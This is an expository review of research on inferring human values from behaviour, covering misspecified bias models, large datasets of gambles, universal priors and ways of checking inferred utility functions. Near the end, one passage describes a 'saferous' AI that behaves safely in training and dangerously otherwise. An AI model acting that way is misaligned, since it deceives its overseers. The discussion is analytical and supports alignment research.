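Steinhardt and Evans show what can happen with a misspecified model, meaning a family of models that does not contain the process that produced the data. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or relax, which leaves it unchanged. Finishing brings her a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. She relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth. An observer knows how much working lowers her utility and wants to infer R, which represents how much she cares about the paper.

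A perfectly rational agent would do the work on day 1 or never, because waiting gains nothing. If Alice were such an agent, relaxing on day 1 would show that R is too small to outweigh the effort of the work. But people often put off things they care about, and psychologists commonly explain this by hyperbolic discounting. On this model, people divide the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures their impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55 today, so a person would rather have $100 today. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because those feel like $3.44 and $3.23 today. When day 30 comes, they will change their mind and take the $100.

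Suppose k is 1, finishing is worth 2.5 to Alice, and she gets this reward the day after she works. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow seems better, at −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. So she relaxes, intending to work tomorrow, and makes the same calculation the next day. On day 9 she works, because otherwise she would lose the reward.

Steinhardt and Evans ran two models on Alice's choices. The "optimal" model assumes that she is rational apart from an unknown amount of random noise. The other model allows that she may also be a hyperbolic discounter. After six days, the optimal model assigned a very high probability to the paper mattering less to her than the work. When she finished the paper on the last day, the model's estimate of R returned to roughly its starting point, because only a high level of noise could explain all her choices. The discounting model never assigned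 a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

A simplified calculation shows how the two models differ. Alice is equally likely to care about the paper or not. In the optimal model, she is also equally likely to be careful, doing the sensible thing 99.9% of the time, or careless, choosing at random each day. The wider model adds a third equally likely type, a procrastinator. A procrastinator who cares about the paper puts the work off until the last day and then does it, following this pattern with 99.9% reliability each day. If she doesn't care, she relaxes throughout.

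| Alice's choices so far | Probability that she cares, optimal model | Probability that she cares, wider model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Relaxed on day 1 | 25% | 38% |
| Relaxed for 3 days | 10% | 35% |
| Relaxed for 6 days | 2% | 34% |
| Relaxed for 8 days | 0.4% | 33% |
| Relaxed for 8 days, then worked | 40% | Over 99% |

The model that assumes Alice acts optimally is most confident just before the evidence shows it is wrong. A machine that acted on it after a week might cancel the paper, in an attempt to help Alice. The wider model does much better, but only because someone had already anticipated procrastination and included it in the list of possible errors.

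Steinhardt and Evans describe other ways an observer can misjudge what a person wants. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew this infers that they wanted a walk. An observer who doesn't account for forgetting infers that a person who keeps forgetting their passwords likes resetting them. Even deciding what counts as an action can require a theory of the mind. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it isn't obvious that the blow is evidence of the pilot's values, and a program that labels actions in videos would classify it one way or the other without anyone noticing.

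The available records also have gaps. Many internet services observe a large number of people, but each only briefly, which makes it hard to tell whether two people have different plans or are at different stages of the same plan. Companies with long records of individuals mostly see those individuals' online activity. Such a record might show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or internship the reading was for.

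### Doughnuts, noodles and human judges

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In its examples, diners walk around a small map with two doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop, and may be wrong about which places are open. Diners who discount hyperbolically may be naive or sophisticated. A naive diner expects to feel the same way later, so he takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated diner with similar tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

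The model infers from the naive diner's walk that either the choices are very noisy or the diner is naive. A naive diner who headed towards the café must like it more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for the longer walk is that the diner wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café.

The researchers compared these conclusions with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the two walks. They knew that the diner had accurate information, and they had seen earlier trips that suggested a taste for the café. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In the second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. The model and the people agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation for each walk, and both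 ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw a diner choose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. A model without time inconsistency infers that the diner prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the diner prefers the café, and 54% of the people thought the diner preferred the café.

That agreement is weaker than it looks, because the 54% has a margin of error of seven points and is compatible with an even split. The diner was also fictional, so no fact about the diner's tastes could show whether the model or the people were right. Evans and colleagues themselves want a standard other than human judgement for evaluating such algorithms. The experiments do show that ordinary observers readily explain behaviour by temptation and ignorance, rather than simply assuming that people want most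 what they choose most often.

The researchers wrote the discount formula, the two types of discounter, the possible false beliefs and the map by hand. The computer calculated which combination best fitted a given walk. It could not have found a bias missing from the list.

### How small an error can ruin the answer

No handwritten list of human errors will be complete. Skalse points out that a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. The practical question is whether a mostly accurate model gives mostly accurate values.

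*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves which errors in an assumed model of human behavior are harmless, under two standards of success. The strict standard requires the inferred reward function to rank all possible policies in the same order as the true one. The looser standard requires only that the two functions have the same best policies.

An observer who assumes noisy rationality can meet the strict standard while being completely wrong about β, the measure of how reliably someone picks the better option, but not while being wrong about anything else. Under the looser standard, the observer can also be wrong about the whole pattern of mistakes, as long as the person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best action most often in every situation. Ben fails this condition if he wants tuna but usually grabs anchovies when he is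 in a hurry. Neither standard allows any error from an observer who assumes perfect rationality.

Other errors are much more dangerous. None of the usual models is robust to a wrong discount rate or to wrong assumptions about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate call the finding about discounting somewhat surprising in their plain-language summary of these results, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), because researchers often choose the rate fairly arbitrarily and may find it hard to determine afterwards.

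An example adapted from their later work shows the problem. A commuter can go straight to the office or stop at a café on the way. She gets a reward of 1 for the direct trip and nothing for either leg of the detour. She multiplies a reward's value by 0.99 for each step of delay, but the observer assumes she uses 0.98. With β at 1, she takes the direct trip 73% of the time.

The observer's data fit the true rewards perfectly, but they fit a bizarre alternative just as well, in which the leg to the café has a reward of −980 and the leg from there to the office has a reward of 1,000. At a discount of 0.98, the detour is worth −980 + 0.98 × 1,000 = 0, as before. If the machine has learned these rewards and someone then corrects the discount to 0.99, the detour is worth −980 + 990 = 10, ten times as much as the direct trip, and the machine will send her to the café every morning. With larger rewards,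 a smaller error in the discount would have the same effect.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a follow-up to Skalse and Abate's 2023 work, proves that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee nearly correct values. In 2023 they had presumed that it would lead to nearly correct values. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when one reverses the other's ranking. Almost all pairs score close to 0.5. In any environment where actions make a difference, even a tiny error in the discount rate makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

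The same holds for errors about the effects of actions. In one grid world, two reward functions are identical if each step may slip diagonally, and both favour moving right. If steps never slip, one rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left. An observer who watches someone only where steps may slip cannot tell which function is correct, and so cannot tell which direction is better where steps never slip.

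The follow-up also proves that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead to badly wrong inferences about the rewards. When β is 1, a shopper who values tuna 0.01 more than anchovies takes it 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite taste takes it 49.75% of the time. They behave almost identically despite having opposite preferences. The theorem holds even if every reward function must have the same overall size, because most of that size can come from rewards that cancel out, like the commuter's −980 and 1,000. The preferences that affect her choices can then be as weak as before.

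These are worst-case results. Nobody would believe that the commuter hates reaching the café, with a penalty of 980, and loves leaving it, and a learner that preferred simple reward functions would choose the true one. Skalse and Abate discuss this possibility. If the true reward function is probably simple, and the learner favors simple ones, a guarantee needs to cover only the simple reward functions. This preference for simplicity may help a method in the spirit of Solomonoff induction with contrived cases like the commuter's, but it won't help with Alice, since "she doesn't care about the paper" is at least as simple as the truth.

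Experiments give some reason to keep improving handwritten models. According to Skalse, *Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021) found that a wrong model of human biases can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. The study also found that some biases can help an observer infer the reward. In one example, two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more from them than from the rational person.

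### Learning the errors from demonstrations

A machine that learned people's biases from data would not need anyone to list them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late.

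Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no program can learn the planner and the rewards together without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations, and tried two additional assumptions. They first trained one version of their program on tasks where the person's goals were given, so that it could learn the person's mistakes. They gave the other version no goals, but started it from the assumption that the person was close to optimal.

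The simulated people moved around random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that held rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, some discounted hyperbolically, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version, which made 12 in all. The program represented the planner as a neural network and received 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known goals, it received the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000.

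To score the inferred rewards, the researchers computed the best plan for them and measured how much of the possible true reward that plan earned.

| How the program modelled the person | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner and goals together, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
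| Learned the planner and goals together, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases was better than assuming the wrong ones. But without the assumption that people are roughly competent, the inferred rewards were nearly useless, scoring 2.6% for all 12 types of person. The identical scores suggest that the network had learned to reproduce behaviour without using the rewards.

That version was also the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted the perfect planner's actions 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the version that started close to optimal, and it was also the most accurate for the other simulated people. Someone choosing between the programs by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that was worst at inferring what people wanted. Steinhardt and Evans had warned of this possibility with a thought experiment, and this result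 showed it in a working system.

The neural network was also an imperfect planner. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning program recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network that had learned from known goals recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. But when the person was noisily rational, the exact program recovered only 8.7%, and the network recovered 91.4%. The researchers recommended combining learning with what people already know about human biases.

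They also acknowledged that their assumptions were strong. A person may make different mistakes in different kinds of task, such as being careful with money but too optimistic about deadlines. People also change as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a 2026 paper by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, allows for this change in two ways. In one, the person's average loss relative to the best fixed strategy becomes negligible over time. In the other, the person gradually becomes noisily rational. The researchers prove guarantees for some methods of inferring preferences, and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases. They don't need to assume that the person is competent from the start, but they still have to assume that the person eventually becomes competent.

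### Fitting theories to a million gambles

Simulated people have only the biases that programmers give them. The richest data on real people's errors concern choices between gambles, such as a sure $6 or a 5% chance of $100. Theorists have studied these choices for almost 300 years. In expected utility theory, people multiply the subjective value of each payoff by its probability, add up the results and choose the gamble with the higher total. In prospect theory, they also distort the probabilities, typically giving too much weight to unlikely events.

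Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, fitted such theories to 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. The full collection, choices13k, contains over a million decisions, according to *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024). The researchers let a neural network find the best curve for how people value money, instead of choosing a formula, and kept the rest of the theory in place. They then relaxed the theory one assumption at a time.

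| Model | What the network was free to learn | Correct predictions of the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The value of each payoff | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | The value of each payoff and the weight of each probability | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two value curves, two weighting curves and when to use each | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Any relation between the two gambles and the choice | 84.81% |

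The unconstrained network predicted best, which shows that people don't value each gamble separately from the alternative. But it explained little and tended to fit noise when data were scarce. The researchers studied where it beat the older theories and used what they found to design the mixture of theories. The mixture predicted almost as well, needed less data, and was easier to understand. One of its value curves gave losses more weight than gains, and one of its weighting curves exaggerated small probabilities, much as psychologists had proposed.

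Which theory performed better depended on the amount of data. Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version, outperformed original prospect theory on datasets as small as those in earlier experiments, but the original did slightly better on the full dataset. Psychologists had preferred the modern version partly because they had tested too few decision problems to see the original's advantage.

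The machine found the curves, but people supplied the idea that a gamble's value is made up of payoffs and probabilities. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) observes that engineers often need only accurate predictions, so they may be tempted to do without such ideas and train an ordinary machine-learning method on a set of human decisions. Peterson and colleagues note that such methods had predicted human choices poorly with the small datasets available before choices13k.

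The data can also be misleading. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that on problems where one gamble was plainly better than the other, people's choices in choices13k were consistently closer to an even split than in other data. A network trained on a laboratory study transferred best to choices13k when the researchers added a model of noisy decisions to the network. The mixture of theories has a special rule for these problems, which predicts a fixed chance that people will take the worse gamble. Part of what the mixture appears to show about human decisions may therefore reflect participants clicking quickly through an online study.

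A model can also predict someone's gambles well without identifying which of their choices are errors. Suppose someone takes a 5% chance of $100 over a sure $6. On expected utility theory, $100 is worth more than 20 times as much to them as $6. If they value money in proportion to its amount, prospect theory implies that they treat the 5% chance as though it were more than 6%. Their other choices can show which theory predicts better, but not whether exaggerating small chances is a mistake that a machine managing their savings should correct or a taste for excitement that it should respect.

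*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) continues the work of combining automated search with older theory. It describes a program that searches for formulas that fit choices13k. The program rediscovered expected utility theory and prospect theory, and its version of prospect theory predicted 82.4% of majority choices, about the same as Peterson and colleagues' version. The best formula also compared the two gambles directly and focused on the advantages of each. A leading general-purpose program for finding formulas made little progress when given up to 36 separate numbers with no indication of how they were related.

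*OptScientist* (2026) makes the dependence on theory explicit. Before its formula search begins, an AI agent turns existing theories of risk, ambiguity and learning from feedback into variables for the search. The system used about 511,000 choices from an earlier prediction competition. One quantity it found useful was the difference between what people had won and what they would have won by choosing the other option.

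*How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) starts from a small library of handwritten rules, such as focusing on the payoff that stands out most or avoiding regret. In three datasets, a few of these rules organised most participants' choices more neatly than standard utility models could explain. This is some evidence that human error can be described briefly, at least for gambles, but it doesn't show that a machine could have found the rules without the library.

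The same approach works for choices that depend on what someone else will do. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted people's choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

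### A language model tuned on psychology experiments

Each of these projects covers one kind of decision. Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025, was meant to cover many. They further trained an existing language model on records of 160 psychological experiments, which contained more than 10 million human choices. The experiments included tests of memory, learning, planning and decisions under risk. The researchers described them in ordinary language so that one model could learn from very different tasks. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen better than existing cognitive models did, and it still worked when the researchers changed the story around a task.

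Centaur was not given a theory of human error. Language models had already learned enough about people to predict many of their survey answers, and training Centaur on people's choices added to that knowledge. But those choices came from 160 experiments that psychologists had designed to isolate particular habits of thought, so the data contained a great deal of the psychologists' knowledge.

One experiment suggests that some of that knowledge also comes from pretraining. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) rewarded language models for reasoning that led to accurate predictions of choices between gambles. The explanations relied on prospect theory in 113 problems, utility theory in 23 and expected utility theory in 19. These theories were presumably in the pretraining data, and the models learned which ones were useful during reinforcement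 learning.

Critics doubt that Centaur's accuracy shows that it thinks like a person. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could repeat a list of 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. Such a model might predict the right choices in familiar experiments but fail to predict what a tired or overloaded person would do. Binz and colleagues see Centaur partly as a tool for building theories. In one case study, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple, readable model did not, and used them to improve the simple model until it fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. This answers the complaint that a large network explains nothing, but it doesn't show that Centaur would predict people's choices in unfamiliar situations.

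The most useful feature of such data for learning values may be that many experiments pay participants for points, so the researchers know roughly what the participants are trying to achieve. Shah and colleagues' program did best when it could learn people's mistakes from tasks with known goals, and a large collection of paid experiments could provide such tasks for real people. But a participant may care more about finishing early than about earning another ten cents. The method would also have to assume that people err in the same ways outside the laboratory, where no experimenter has set the goal.

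## How much prior knowledge a universal prior already contains

All of this work on human error required researchers to supply some knowledge of people. A universal method is supposed to need very little, because its hypotheses already include every computable model of a person. But the right model still has to be identified among them. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) mention Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible 410-page book, in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. The library is useless for looking anything up, because directions to a particular book would be as complex as its text.

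Whatever a universal prior assumes about people is in its starting weights, and these depend on the reference machine.

### What a few bits do to the odds

Suppose two hypotheses about Ben are equally long in one programming language, but the true one is c bits longer than the false one in another. Changing to the second language multiplies the odds against the true hypothesis by 2^c. The odds go from even to about a thousand to one if c is 10, and to about 10^301 to one if c is 1,000.

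A thousand bits is only 125 characters of program text. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes an easy way to create such a difference. A designer adds to an existing language one very short code that runs a long program of the designer's choice. Any library of ready-made functions has a milder version of this effect.

Evidence can undo the shift. An observation that is twice as probable under the true hypothesis as under its rival provides one bit of evidence. The table shows how many observations would bring the odds back to even.

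| Strength of each observation | Needed for c = 10 | Needed for c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more probable if the true hypothesis holds | 73 | 7,273 |
| Twice as probable | 10 | 1,000 |
| One of Ben's purchases, on average | 5 | 455 |
| Equally probable under both hypotheses | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The row for Ben uses the noisy-rationality formula with the same numbers as before. If he shops once a week, an observer needs about a month to offset ten bits and almost nine years to offset a thousand.

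### Long records, short records and costly mistakes

A thousand extra bits can add 693 to the error bound, which is less than 0.1% of a million predictions. But a bound of 693 guarantees nothing if the record contains only 500 choices.

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that for any two fixed machines, the complexity per bit of a record converges to the same value as the record grows. But if the record is fixed first, two machines can disagree about its complexity by any amount. Anyone trying to learn a particular person's values from the data available today is in the second situation.

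The choice of universal prior can matter forever for an agent that acts as well as predicts, as in Kosoy's example of an AIXI that expects hell if it changes its action. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how to build such a "dogmatic prior" around any computable policy, however bad. They give half the prior weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives no more reward once it deviates. They then add the weights of the original universal prior, each multiplied by ε/2, where ε is a small number.

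As long as the agent obeys, the punishing world and the original mixture make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, the punishing world keeps about 99% of the weight. The expected value of disobeying is then less than 0.01, and the agent will obey as long as it expects more than that from following the policy.

The factor of ε/2 lowers the other hypotheses' weights by only about 7.6 bits. A predictor that started with this prior would lose at most 7.6 bits in total compared with one that started with the original prior, but the agent may lose almost all the reward it could have earned. For example, an assistant nearly certain that a can of tuna would ruin Ben's life would always buy anchovies, so it would never learn that the tuna was harmless.

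Leike and Hutter also prove that if an agent has a finite lifetime, any policy is the best under some universal prior. Meulemans and colleagues note that making the agent explore can reduce this problem. But exploring means sometimes taking actions that look inferior, which is acceptable when choosing groceries but not when choosing a patient's medicine.

### Whether natural machines agree

Kosoy replies that all natural machines lead to similar priors, just as she expects all natural definitions of an agent's values to give similar answers.

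Some experiments support the first part. Zenil, Badillo and colleagues (2017), in *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution*, compared how often different machines produce each string, using machines that ranged from transducers, which have only a fixed number of internal states, to full Turing machines. The machines' rankings of strings by frequency were correlated, and became more alike as the machines became more powerful. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) describes similar agreement in work that ran trillions of small Turing machines, but the agreement is for simple strings, which the machines produce often.

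The transducer experiment used descriptions of 8 to 22 bits, and a description of someone's values would presumably be far longer. Two languages can also rank hypotheses in the same order but differ by hundreds of bits on the gap between two hypotheses. Zenil and colleagues ran experiments because, as they point out, the invariance theorem doesn't specify how quickly the effect of the choice of machine fades.

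In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried and failed to identify the natural machines mathematically. The approach rested on the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. If computers emulated one another at random, the long-run share of time spent on each one could serve as its natural weight. Müller proved that no such stable shares exist for the set of all computers, and the reason suggests that other attempts to remove the constants will fail too. Restricting the set of computers may remove some of the dependence on the choice of machine, but someone has to choose the restriction.

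According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Solomonoff found an objective universal machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. He thought subjectivity was a desirable and necessary part of the method.

Kosoy may still be right about natural languages. If they differ by only a few dozen bits on hypotheses about people, observing Ben's shopping for a few months would make up for a poor choice of language, but if they differ by many thousands, observing his whole life might not be enough. We can't tell which from the experiments on short strings.

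### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two defenses of Solomonoff induction undermine each other. Defenders answer the complaint that the prior depends on the machine by saying that all such priors converge as data accumulate. Because nobody can compute the prior, they also say that people can use computable approximations.

The predictions of different Solomonoff priors converge because the priors give probability zero to exactly the same events. A standard theorem guarantees that when two priors meet this condition, their predictions converge with probability 1 under either prior. But every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, such as the one in which every term differs from the prior's prediction. Two computable approximations to a Solomonoff prior may give probability zero to different sequences, and then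 the theorem doesn't apply.

For example, one predictor might treat every bit as the toss of a fair coin, while another starts with half its weight on the coin and half on a program that prints only zeros. After ten zeros, the second predictor gives another zero a probability of 99.95%, while the first still gives it 50%. If the zeros continue, the second becomes ever more certain that they will never end, which the first always gives a probability of zero. The coin-tossing predictor is a very poor approximation, but any computable predictor will fail to learn some pattern that another could learn. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that applies to such cases. If one prior gives some probability to something that another rules out, it must also give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they see the same evidence.

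A defender could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. These would converge, but the restriction would be the kind of substantial assumption about the world that the universal prior was meant to avoid. A defender could instead say that an agent's real prior is the uncomputable one and that approximations are only tools for reporting it. Neth doubts that any physical agent can have a prior that it cannot compute.

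A defender therefore has to give up either guaranteed convergence or a usable method. Two practical systems may still come to agree about Ben, since his shopping is unlikely to be a sequence designed to defeat one of them. But their designers can't assume that enough data will correct for the choice of language.

### Whether any prior deserves the name "universal"

Sterkenburg goes further and argues that no universal method of prediction exists. He starts from two requirements the philosopher Hilary Putnam set out in 1963: a universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. No method can satisfy both. Solomonoff induction satisfies the first but only comes close to the second.

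Sterkenburg argues that anyone using such a method must at some point stop the computation and act on the current approximation. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and will miss some patterns, but if no program could make that decision, nobody could use the method in the first place.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the ideal method works. Feeding the machines tosses of a biased coin instead of a fair one produces the same class of priors, although a program's weight then no longer depends only on its length. The guarantee of learning comes from giving every computable hypothesis some weight. Since any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some machine, advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than advice to consider many hypotheses, and he questions whether all the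 mathematics was needed to reach it.

Behind his argument are the "no free lunch" results, which show that no learner can do better than chance across all possible problems. Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example. An unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8, and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and exactly one in nineteen of them gives each possible answer for 0. For instance,

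x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

reduced to its remainder after division by 19, fits all three observations and turns 0 into 9. A learner that gives every function the same weight learns nothing about the numbers it hasn't seen.

Earlier experience doesn't solve this by itself, because a series of problems can be treated as one larger problem. A learner that has studied a million shoppers has no reason to expect anything of the next one unless it already assumes that shoppers resemble each other. The result therefore applies to data-driven methods as much as to universal ones. A preference for simplicity avoids this problem for prediction by favouring some functions from the start, but Mindermann and Armstrong argued that it may not do the same for values.

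### The defenders' answer

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that every learner needs a bias. They replace absolute simplicity with accessibility, or how briefly someone can specify a thing given everything they can already look up. A person with no resources has to write out all of *Hamlet* to specify it. Someone with a web connection needs only a short command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title.

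In their version, the reference machine can consult a store of information, q, which might be a snapshot of the web. Let p be the code of any rival predictor and x the data. Measure each predictor's loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the data. They prove that

loss of the universal predictor − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x | q) + a constant.

I(p : x | q) is the amount by which the universal predictor's loss would fall if it were given p as well as q. The constant depends only on the underlying machine. So a rival can beat the universal predictor by 50 bits only if its code contains roughly 50 bits of information about the data that q lacks. A second theorem shows that a short program can't be expected to create such information, even using random numbers. If the store doesn't contain Ben's next year of shopping, no designer can write a predictor that does much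 better than the universal one, except by luck.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary, because anyone with a better language can put it in the store. But it guarantees only that no accessible rival will do much better, and the predictions may still be poor. The guarantee also applies only to predictors that state probabilities. If a predictor has to commit to a 0 or a 1 each time, some sequence will make it wrong every time, even though either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time on that sequence. An assistant that has to choose one can for Ben has to commit in this way.

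The predictor is also uncomputable, so Neth's and Sterkenburg's objections to approximations still apply. The theorem doesn't distinguish between two explanations of Ben's behaviour that predict the same purchases, since they have the same loss. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a related problem in safety training. An AI system trained on safe responses may have learned to be safe or to be "saferous", meaning safe under training conditions and dangerous otherwise, and the training data fit both equally well.

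### Putting knowledge of people into the language

A universal predictor that stores the web has more than "little prior knowledge", but Ebtekar and colleagues show that adding any finite store is equivalent to choosing another reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter propose putting existing scientific knowledge before the data, and observe that the original choice of machine matters less as more knowledge is added. Young's training method spreads its initial weight over all universal machines and updates on a dataset, and the result is also a Solomonoff prior.

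Suppose describing Ben takes a million bits in a bare language, but only 10,000 in a language that already describes people in general. Using the second language lowers the bound on total error in predicting him from about 693,000 to about 6,900. The 990,000 bits saved are prior knowledge, whether a psychologist wrote them or a computer extracted them from text.

How the learner uses this knowledge also matters. Ebtekar and colleagues compare a predictor that treats earlier cases as the beginning of one long sequence with a predictor that starts afresh on each case but can look up the earlier ones. If a million shoppers in a row have chosen tuna, the first predictor gives a probability close to 1 that the next shopper will too, while the second keeps the probability of a different choice at or above a fixed minimum. The second predictor's guarantee applies to each shopper separately, so the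 bound on its total error grows with the number of shoppers. That may be acceptable if it avoids assuming that an unusual person wants what everyone else wants.

Universal and data-driven methods therefore both rely on prior knowledge, and differ mainly in where they get it and how widely it applies. An observer using a bare language would treat Kosoy's alien Zerg the same way as Ben, but might need an impractically long record of either. With a language full of facts about people, the observer would need far fewer observations of Ben, but could start by treating the Zerg as strange humans. If the correct hypothesis about the Zerg started 1,000 bits behind the strange-human one, and each Zerg choice were as informative as one of Ben's, the observer would need about 455 choices to bring the two hypotheses to even odds.

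## Whether an inferred value system can be checked

An observer who starts with a wrong hypothesis about the Zerg can expect to discover the error if the hypothesis leads to wrong forecasts. Taylor's main objection to Kosoy's plan was that a wrong conclusion about values may not lead to wrong forecasts. For example, Ben makes the same purchases in a hurry whether he likes anchovies at such times or takes them by mistake. Taylor therefore thought the designers would have to solve cognitive science, decision theory and the choice of prior on the first attempt.

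Taylor preferred systems that rely on short-term predictions of people, such as what someone would do or approve of next. Designers can test a mix of good and bad predictors against what happens and keep the good ones, so somewhat mistaken assumptions about human behaviour would probably do little harm. Designers can't use this method to sort good accounts of a person's values from bad ones. Taylor accepted that designers might still use accurate predictions badly, but she expected that problem to be much easier than solving cognitive science.

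### Scoring well with the wrong values

Taylor's objection would matter less if the model that best predicts a person's behaviour usually described correctly what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans's example of someone who does dull work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100 shows why designers can't assume this. The table scores three invented models of this person. Each model assigns 99% probability to its predicted behaviour for each day. A model's loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the person's actual behaviour, so lower is better.

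| Model of the person | Days predicted correctly | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys dull work | 99 | 5.6 |
| Works for the goal, with every detail right | 100 | 1.0 |
| Works for the goal, but wrongly expects three days of rest on the way | 97 | 14.8 |

The first model ranks above the third, although the third correctly describes what the person wants. A machine that acted on the first model might try to help the person by arranging more dull work.

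Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to a person's goals and focusing on those. If day 100 counted ten times as much as any other day, the first model's loss would rise to 47.0 and the third's only to 14.9. But the designer would have to know beforehand that day 100 was the important one. That is easy if it is the day of an exam or a wedding, but much harder when the machine is supposed to discover the person's goals.

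### Kosoy's proposed tests

Kosoy's first answer to Taylor was to define what counts as success in the psychological research and leave the research itself to the machine. Such delegation works well in mathematics, where a proof checker rejects bad proofs however the machine found them, but nobody has a similar checker for values. A high score on Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness couldn't show that the measure identifies what people care about.

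The designers would still have to get a short mathematical definition right without feedback, instead of a whole psychology. This is an improvement because other people can look for counterexamples to a short definition before any machine acts on it. Commenters found counterexamples to her uniqueness conjecture this way.

Kosoy agreed that testing was very hard, but suggested using a superintelligent mathematical oracle, a machine that only answers formal questions. It could work out which of two precisely described scenarios an inferred utility function ranks higher, and people could judge whether that ranking was sensible. For example, the function should rank a world in which Ben eats dinner above one in which he starves. She conceded that the scenarios would have to be fairly simple. A function could pass every test and still give a high ranking to a terrible outcome that nobody had thought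 to describe.

Even so, she argued that simple tests would be much stronger evidence for a utility function that designers had principled reasons to trust than for an AI without such a theory behind it. Whether she is right depends on how likely a wrong function is to pass the tests. Suppose the designers are already 90% sure of the function, and a wrong one would pass all the tests half the time. Passing then raises their confidence only to about 95%. If mistakes in a principled method tend to show up everywhere, a wrong function might pass only one time in twenty, and passing would raise their confidence above 99%. The tests would probably reveal a reversed sign at once, but they might miss a function that treated people's hurried choices as their real preferences.

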